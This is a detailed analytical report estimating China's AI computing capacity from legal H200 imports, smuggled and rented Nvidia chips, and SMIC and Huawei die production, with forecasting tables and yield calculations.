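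Nvidia's sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. Nvidia has not disclosed a price, but at $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion to $24 billion. Sales in earlier quarters are unlikely to explain the difference, because deliveries were negligible then. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the stockpile, or perhaps Nvidia booked the sales to customers outside China. Reuters's sources may also be wrong about the number of chips.

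The sales figure fits the reported deliveries. If all ten Chinese companies that Washington had approved by May received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, but "several" suggests that fewer than ten did. The best estimate for 2026 is therefore tens of thousands of H200s on the mainland, probably under 100,000. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly 52 million H100e the world will have at the end of the year if recent growth holds, so annual forecasts that counted on large H200 imports were too high.

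A count by ownership would include the Hong Kong chips if Chinese companies have paid for them. A count by location would include them only if it treats Hong Kong as part of China, and a count by use would exclude them until they are running. Some chips have also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to Reuters. An H200 that leaves Taiwan with an American licence and enters China without Beijing's permission could be counted in both the legal and the smuggled totals.

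### A larger order for a weaker chip

Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, may soon replace the H200 as the main legal import. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards. The order's list price is more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 per card. If the card is below the 4,800 TPP limit, each one provides at most 0.30 H100e and the whole order provides at most about 900,000 H100e, roughly as much as the H200 cap.

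There is no report yet that Nvidia has delivered these cards, and Beijing could block them as it has blocked most of the H200s. Nvidia's outlook for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). However, Nvidia may not count graphics card sales in that category.

That outlook is weak evidence, because Nvidia made the same assumption for the quarter that ended in October and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China. Kress's statement that shipments have stopped is better evidence for the next few months, though she didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

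### How to put this in a forecast

Because the US and Chinese governments can each allow or block these imports, a single growth rate is not useful for projecting them. Forecasters can instead assign a probability to each of three outcomes for a given year: sales reach the cap, sales fall short of it, or no sales occur. The probabilities below are only illustrative, but they are consistent with past sales. Washington has allowed sales twice, and both times Chinese companies took a small fraction of the chips on offer.

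| Outcome for the year | Probability | H200s imported | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales reach the cap | 10% | 890,000 | 89,000 |
| Partial flow | 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| No sales | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **139,000** |

Nearly two-thirds of the average comes from the least likely outcome, in which imports reach the cap. Raising the chance of that outcome from 10% to 20%, and lowering the chance of a partial flow by the same amount, would lift the average to 218,000 but leave the median at 100,000. Forecasters who agree about almost everything can therefore publish quite different averages, so readers need to know whether a forecast gives the average or the median.

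Projections to 2030 must also assume how long a policy lasts. With a 40% chance of no legal H200 sales in each year, the chance of none from 2027 through 2030 is under 3% (0.4⁴) if a simulation draws each year independently, but 40% if the 2027 outcome persists. The right figure is probably between the two, because policy on the H20 and H200 has changed within months, while Beijing's wish to rely less on American chips looks more durable. A simulation should also lower its estimate of smuggling in years when legal sales are high.

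## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

When Chinese companies can't legally buy an American chip, they can buy a smuggled one inside China or rent one in a data centre abroad. Renting was generally legal until November 2026. Neither shows up clearly in the sellers' accounts, so estimators start from known cases and then guess how much is undiscovered, and that guess usually affects the estimate more than the known cases do.

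Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) contains the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Every smuggled chip must first leave the legitimate supply chain (diversion) and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller (resale). Epoch AI estimates the total separately at each stage and then blends the two results.

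### The alleged cases

Epoch AI lists a dozen cases of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the compute.

US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100e. The indictment gives a figure of only $510 million for servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers that intermediary ordered for the defendants went there. The charges remain unproven.

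Thailand's limited data-centre capacity offers some support for the allegation. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion of the servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred megawatts. The estimate of more than 100 megawatts looks right. If half of the 80,000 chips were H100s at 700 watts each and half were B200s at about 1,000 watts, the chips alone would draw 68 megawatts, and a whole data centre would draw roughly twice that.

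The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled and counts them as 111,000 H100e, because most appear to be from the newer Blackwell generation. Megaspeed denies smuggling. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had found "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Grunewald reports that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

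Most of the other cases are far smaller. In the third largest, which involves about 10,000 H100s, the chief executive of the Singaporean company Aperia has pleaded not guilty. The evidence is stronger in at least one case, where a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global.

### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI discounts these allegations before using them. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides the remainder by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that has come to light.

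Epoch AI estimates a median detection rate of 25% for chip smuggling, based partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments.

The median diversion-side estimate is about 530,000 H100e. If 25% of smuggling is detected, that implies about 132,000 H100e of known smuggling after the discounts, a little under half of the amount alleged in the cases. The table applies three detection rates to both figures.

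| Share of smuggling detected | Total, from all 282,000 H100e alleged | Total, from the discounted 132,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 165,000 |

The last column covers nearly the same range as Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion side, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI puts that rate at 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. At 60%, the discounted total would be 220,000.

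Dividing by a detection rate also makes the result very sensitive to single cases. At a 25% rate, every chip in a known case adds three undetected chips to the estimate. If Megaspeed's chips were all abroad, as Nvidia maintains, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e, and the estimate of undetected smuggling would fall in proportion.

A new case could have the opposite effect. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The average price, about $31,000 per chip, is the same as in the Supermicro case. If the mix of models was also the same, the shipments would total roughly 420,000 H100e, one and a half times the total on Epoch AI's list.

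This claim comes from two people who know the executive, and some of the chips may be the same ones missing from Megaspeed. But if the claim is true and the overlap is small, the known cases would add up to about 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, detected or not. Multiplying the new total by four would still be a mistake, because a discovery that large would be evidence that more smuggling had taken place and that less of it was still hidden.

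### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI bases its resale estimate on the market inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal, and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Sales per vendor are much less certain. Many had only dozens of chips, while one described a single order for 2,000.

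For 2024, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges gives a total in four steps:

1. The number of vendors is between 38 and 150. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 75.
2. Each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a midpoint of about 1,600.
3. Multiplying the two gives roughly 118,000 chips.
4. About 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, and users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 144,000.

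The model's own result should be higher than this, because a handful of very large sellers would pull the average above the midpoint.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sellers from April to July, when Nvidia could not sell the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in that period, and that one seller accounted for almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

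The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion estimate by averaging random draws from both, giving diversion more weight. The combined median is 660,000, which is above the 615,000 midpoint of the two medians even though diversion has the lower median. Some of the 660,000 therefore comes from the averaging, which raises the median because both distributions have a long tail of high values.

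Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two sides' errors are independent. But the two sides share some evidence. Five of the dozen diversion cases also appear on the resale list, and the Financial Times's $1 billion figure may include some of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. The interval should probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Why chip counts agree better than compute

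CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives the earlier estimate for 2024, with a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips. CNAS thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. Its simulation added up many small orders through shell companies and a few large ones through cloud companies acting as fronts.

As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers this data patchy and likely unreliable, and two sellers could easily have advertised the same chips.

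ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and simulated 2025 itself. Epoch AI compares the results with its own, after rerunning the CNAS model:

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Through 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

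Epoch AI's cumulative figure is 23% higher in chips and 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because the estimates rest on different assumptions about which models smugglers chose. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s. The share was about 67% in the CNAS model, where the rest were mostly A100s, which count for a third as much. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, which count for 2.5 H100e each, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

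Epoch AI has the better evidence for 2025. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular and most widely available smuggled chip, the Supermicro indictment mentions B200s from April, and the missing Megaspeed chips seem to be mostly Blackwells.

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e is also slightly inconsistent. It adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 to 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each 2024 chip as a full H100. Using the CNAS model's 2024 figure of 103,000 H100e would lower the total to 415,000. The 90% interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, is too wide for the same reason as the interval for ChinaTalk's overall count. If the errors in the two years were independent, it would be roughly 250,000 to 1.1 million.

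The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS result, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the resale part of its estimate, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions about the market could affect all three.

### Evidence since April 2026

Public documents identify very few smuggled chips directly. In September, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a search of procurement and trade records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

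At about $32,000 each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would have cost $15 billion, so Kondi's shipments amount to about 0.1% of that amount. Kondi thinks the records almost certainly understate the volume. The records show that smuggling continues but not how large it is, as do seizures such as the one described in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

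If the whole $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records consisted of AI servers, that would be about 100,000 chips at manufacturers' prices, or a fifth of Epoch AI's chip count. The number would be lower at black-market prices, which can be twice as high.

Nanos and colleagues point to a bigger discrepancy: by value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The ratio is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. The discrepancy also suggests that the Malaysian gap misses some servers, since Chinese customs would list a Taiwanese server that passed through Malaysia as Taiwanese.

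The price of the servers is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers China imported from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far too much for ordinary servers. They estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips. If all the chips were B300s, they would provide about 550,000 H100e, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. This figure is rough because some of the money paid for ordinary servers and some chips would have arrived by other routes.

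The same firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China first appeared in Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. It excludes the chips that Nvidia designed for China. It comes from a proprietary model that tracks where chips go, so outsiders can't check it, and converting it to compute takes two guesses:

| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | If all the chips are H100s | If half are B200s |
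|---|---|---|
| The whole data centre | 1.1 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| The chips alone | 2.1 million H100e | 3.1 million H100e |

The top row fits the other evidence better. Epoch AI's median through 2025 plus 550,000 H100e for 2026 comes to 1.2 million. The bottom row would require smuggling well above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

The highest figure comes from Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Zitron (2026), in *The Hater’s Guide To Megaspeed*, relays its claim that smuggling may account for more than 20% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, or over $43 billion. At the prices and mix of models in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 1.4 million chips, or 2.4 million H100e, in a single year. The chips would need close to 2.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, much more than even SemiAnalysis has traced to China over several years,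 so the claim is probably far too high.

A projection depends on how smuggling changes as the world makes more chips. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled compute tripled from 2024 to 2025. If world sales followed the 2.5-fold annual trend, they reached about 12 million H100e in 2025, and smuggling took roughly 3% of new compute in 2024 and 4% in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, the same percentages would mean 1.0 to 1.2 million smuggled H100e, about twice the number implied by the $11 billion of trade. Smuggling may therefore have grown more slowly than world output in 2026, though the trade data are only a partial count. In April, Epoch AI called the outlook unclear but thought the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations might help reduce the flow.

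### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In early November 2026 he was still defending the Megaspeed audit, saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek reported that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and that a Justice Department official knew of no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

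The testimony resolves the main public dispute over whether smuggling happens, but it does little to establish how much is smuggled. Nvidia's audit is still the main evidence that Megaspeed's missing chips stayed abroad, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in that finding.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Renting is harder to estimate than smuggling, even though most of it has been legal, because there are no indictments to draw on and cloud companies don't disclose which customers use which chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented compute is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

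ChinaTalk started with data centres abroad that Chinese companies had built or reserved. The most important is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk added other projects for Alibaba and Tencent in Southeast Asia, and rougher ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then applied a multiplier to account for rentals that nobody has found. Like Epoch AI's detection rate, this multiplier is largely a guess. ChinaTalk says the least is known about how many chips Chinese companies rent from smaller specialist cloud companies.

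SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. The two companies' biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, was on course for perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents, or about 625,000 H100e, by the summer of 2026. That cluster alone would equal 60% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all rented compute. If it reached that size, ChinaTalk's estimate is now too low.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, worked from the other direction, starting with everything the cloud companies own:

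1. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 through 2025.
2. Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, about 16 million remain.
3. Without the compute that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers, about 11 million remain.
4. A further correction for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million that customers anywhere could rent.

King uses the 9 million as an upper bound. For the lower bound, she adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported and gets about 670,000 H100e. She thinks the true total is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

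The 9 million figure is so high because it would leave no chips for the cloud companies' other customers. It is more useful as a denominator for calculating the share of available compute that Chinese companies rent. That share would be about 11% at ChinaTalk's median and about 7% at King's lower bound. Both seem plausible, as does 20%, the top of ChinaTalk's range (1.8 million H100e).

Southeast Asia at least has room for this much compute. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese press report from August 2026, cites research showing that customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor, up from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023. At the world average of about 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, 2.3 gigawatts could run about 1.5 million H100e. But much of that capacity is not yet running, and not all of it is for AI or for Chinese customers.

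Estimates of smuggling and renting can also overlap. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips equal 111,000 H100e whether smugglers took them to China or Chinese customers rent them in Malaysia. The dispute over where they are affects estimates of how much compute is located in China, but may hardly affect estimates of how much Chinese companies use. An estimator who takes smuggled chips from one source and rented chips from another could count the same chips twice.

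Some smuggled chips are also for rent inside China. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers there. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, the servers belong in the smuggling estimate because they are physically in China.

### Whether to count rented chips as China's

The best argument for counting rented chips is that an estimate without them would miss much of the hardware behind China's best models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Chinese press report describes a common compromise in which companies train models abroad and run them at home. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training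 its models on a cluster of recent Nvidia chips in Thailand.

ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. This objection is weak because the chips that exchange data constantly during training are all in the same place, and developers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. A reader made the same point in a comment on ChinaTalk's article and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Those restrictions would affect only some kinds of training.

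The case against counting rented chips as China's is that China doesn't control them. Patel and colleagues argue that the United States can monitor what Chinese developers do on these chips and can cut off access almost instantly, which it can't do with chips in China. The rental fees also go to American companies, and the same chips could serve American customers the next month. Even if the chips were counted as China's, the United States could still use them in a crisis.

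Events in late 2026 support the claim that access is easy to withdraw. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency had begun mapping the rentals. By 9 November, Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The new BIS rule followed ten days later. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

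Both arguments are sound, but they concern different periods. Estimates of what Chinese developers could train in 2025 or 2026 should include rented chips. These chips are also the part of China's compute that the US government could most easily cut off, so a projection to 2030 should report the total with and without them.

### Almost half

Grunewald's claim of November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute can be checked against these estimates. Chinese companies had about 1.37 million H100e from legal imports and domestic designers at the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's count. The share from the other two channels depends on whose medians one adds:

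| Smuggled chips | Rented chips | Combined share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100e | King's lower bound, 670,000 | 45% |
| Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e | King's lower bound, 670,000 | 49% |
| ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100e | ChinaTalk, 1,026,000 | 52% |
| Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e | ChinaTalk, 1,026,000 | 55% |

"Almost half" is therefore a fair summary, and perhaps slightly low. But that figure uses medians, and the share would be 39% with the low ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and ChinaTalk's range for renting, or 71% with the high ends.

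The data used in this check also predate the claim. Legal imports added little in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered the mainland after Washington allowed the sales. Whether the share rose or fell that year depends mostly on how the growth in smuggling and renting compared with the output of China's own factories.

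## Domestic manufacture of processor dies

In 2026 Chinese factories can probably make more processor dies than Huawei can turn into AI chips, because memory is scarcer. The size of the surplus is hard to estimate, since SMIC publishes no figures for its advanced production. Analysts start from the number of wafers SMIC can process and work forward:

**Good AI dies per year = wafer starts per month × 12 × Huawei's share × AI share × dies per wafer × yield**

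Huawei's share is the part of SMIC's advanced capacity used to make Huawei's chips. The AI share is the part of Huawei's wafers used for Ascend dies rather than phone processors and other chips.

### A worked example for 2026

Grunewald's calculation for 2026 goes like this:

1. SMIC starts 60,000 advanced wafers a month, or 720,000 a year.
2. Huawei gets 75% of them, or 540,000.
3. Half of Huawei's wafers are for AI chips, which leaves 270,000.
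4. Each die measures 666 square millimetres, about the size of those in the 910C. Roughly 80 fit on a wafer, for a total of 21.6 million.
5. Some of those dies are defective. Reports put the yield at 35%, 40% or 65%.

The result is roughly 9 to 10 million good dies, a yield of 42% to 46%. The three reported yields individually give 7.6, 8.6 and 14.0 million.

The 80 in step 4 comes from geometry. Wafers are discs 300 millimetres across and dies are rectangles, so some dies would hang over the edge. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a standard approximation is:

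**Dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)**

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, which is 106 here. The second takes off about 26 for the edge.

The inputs in the first three steps are much less certain. If SMIC began 2026 at 45,000 wafers a month and reached 60,000 only in December, the average would be about 52,500, and every result would fall by an eighth.

The allocation to AI also looks high. Steps 2 and 3 together give Ascend dies 37.5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs. The 910C has two dies and the 910B has one, so that is about 2.5 million dies. At a 40% yield, making them would take 6,500 wafers a month, or around 15% of the capacity SMIC was due to have by the end of 2025.

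### Huawei's much smaller plan

Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to a September 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That is about a sixth of Grunewald's result.

Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a newer chip with four, which adds up to exactly 1.6 million dies. The plan's figure is therefore the number of dies Huawei expected to use, not the number SMIC could make, which may have been much higher. At a 40% yield, 1.6 million dies would need only 4,200 wafers a month, or 7% of 60,000. New production could be lower still, because the plan includes dies Huawei already had in stock.

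A memory shortage is the most likely reason for planning so few. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have more than enough capacity by the end of 2025 but that Huawei would run short of HBM. Bloomberg's sources also described yields as underwhelming and said joining two dies in one package was difficult.

Their numbers may also be too low. They gave up to 1 million dies for 2025, but Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascends for that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs. Together these would contain nearly 1.5 million dies.

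Huawei's needs now seem to exceed the plan. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, close to the number that Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. With two processor dies per chip and 80% of packages surviving assembly, Huawei would need about 3.75 million dies. That is more than twice the Bloomberg figure but well under half of Grunewald's.

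### Yield and die size

If a single defect ruins a die, and defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is:

**Yield = e^(−A × D)**

A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Doubling the area squares the yield, so if 50% of a process's dies work at one size, only 25% work at twice that size.

Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 phone processor. If 70% of these processors work, the process has 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. At the same defect density, 18% of the dies in the 910C would work. The table compares this 18% with the three reported yields and shows the yield that each defect density would give for a 400-square-millimetre die, about the size of those in the Ascend 950.

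| Yield at 666 mm² | Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Good 666 mm² dies per wafer | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.26 | 35% | 14 | 51 |
| 35% | 0.16 | 53% | 28 | 76 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 58% | 32 | 83 |
| 65% | 0.06 | 77% | 52 | 111 |

The 950's smaller dies let Huawei get more compute from each wafer. Each chip has two dies, so at a 40% yield for the larger die, a wafer makes 2.6 times as many 950s as 910Cs. Compute per wafer rises only about 1.7-fold, because a 950 has two-thirds of the 910C's rated speed in H100e. The advantage is greatest when yields are low, which mattered because Huawei was about to depend on SMIC for nearly all of its dies.

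The formula also gives about 320 phone processors or 14 dies for the 910C per wafer at the defect density in the top row, so SMIC has had reason to favour phones. Patel and colleagues think Huawei could give up many of those phone chips with little strategic harm, since Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still get processors from TSMC. The AI share therefore depends partly on Huawei's choices, and it could rise quickly if memory stopped being the constraint.

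Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and a chip designer can disable a faulty core and still sell the die. Reported yields of 35% and 65% may differ partly because only one includes these partly disabled dies.

Comparisons of yield between companies can also mislead. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90% for TSMC's, but note that yield depends on the chip's design. If TSMC's figure came from smaller dies than SMIC's, the comparison would exaggerate the gap between the two companies' manufacturing.

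The 950 also uses a newer SMIC process, N+3, which may have more defects than the process used for the 910C. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), based on a teardown of a phone processor, concludes that low yields will make N+3 unviable for large AI chips. That seems too strong, because Epoch AI reports that the 950PR, the version of the 950 with slower memory, was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. A yield of 35% would make the dies expensive, but Huawei can't legally buy them from a better manufacturer.

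### How much capacity SMIC has

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this projection conservative. According to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times had reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, an even faster expansion.

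The lowest figure comes from Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand* (February 2026), in which two sources said China made fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, apparently per month. The table shows Grunewald's calculation with this figure and the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yield | Good dies at 20,000 wafers a month | Good dies at 60,000 wafers a month |
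|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.5 million | 7.6 million |
| 40% | 2.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 65% | 4.7 million | 14.0 million |

At 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei could run short of dies as well as memory. About 70% of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950s, which have smaller dies, so more fit on each wafer. Making all 1.5 million chips would take about 5,500 wafers a month at the defect density that corresponds to a 40% yield, and about 11,000 at the density that corresponds to an 18% yield. Under Grunewald's shares, Huawei's AI chips would get 7,500 of the 20,000 wafers. That would be enough at the lower defect density but not at the higher one, unless Huawei had leftover dies to use.

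Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* also cites the bank UBS, and treats its figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 as the existing capacity for chips of 28 nanometres and below. If that is right, the capacity of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines must be considerably smaller. But the UBS sentence it quotes is about "capacity expansion", so the figure may be the capacity that factories added that year. In that case, UBS's target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 would be easier to reach.

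Estimates of SMIC's capacity could be too high if they are based on tool purchases. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key tools early and might not be able to use them in 2026 because it still lacked the supporting equipment.

Zhao expected SMIC to add capacity for around 40,000 wafers a month during 2026 across all its processes. Raising advanced capacity from 45,000 to 60,000 would use three-eighths of that. TrendForce reported in August that SMIC added 8,000 in the second quarter. At that pace it would add 32,000 over a year, a little less than Zhao expected but enough to include the 15,000 advanced wafers.

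Reports from the second half of 2026 are clearer about demand than about capacity. SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC was running at 93.7% of its total capacity. SMIC aims for about 95% and keeps the rest for research, so it has almost no idle lines to switch to AI chips.

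SMIC then reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter. Zhao credited AI-related demand that grew faster than expected (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), but the products he named were power, specialty memory and controller chips, so the record is weak evidence about processor die production.

SMIC can be short of capacity even while Huawei has a surplus of dies. Nikkei Asia's sources said that central and local governments help decide which designers get capacity, and that Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. The smaller designers could therefore be short of wafers while Huawei's production is limited by memory.

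None of these reports confirms the 60,000, and a projection should probably allow for a range of 20,000 to 60,000 in 2026. The official ambitions for later years are more doubtful. One of Nikkei Asia's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years and then add another 500,000 by 2030. SMIC's entire capacity, including its oldest processes, was equivalent to about 490,000 300-millimetre wafers a month in mid-2026. The 2030 target would therefore require adding about as much advanced capacity as SMIC has in total, which would take more than 12 years if monthly capacity grew by 40,000 wafers each year.

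### Huawei's own factories and Hua Hong

Huawei is also building its own factories, which are the main way production could exceed the SMIC path. The Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, one due to start production by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. At full capacity, the three together could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time.

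Huawei has spent enough to make domestic die manufacture credible. Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. It has also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

There is little sign yet of large output from the Huawei-linked plants. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia described one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot lines, while another, Dongguan Guangmao, still only aimed to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. In August, James still called SMIC China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry. This is weak evidence that the Huawei plants are late, because a foundry makes chips for other companies and a plant that serves only Huawei might not count as one. A forecaster could reasonably leave these plants out of the 2026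 estimate and use a wide range for their output in later years.

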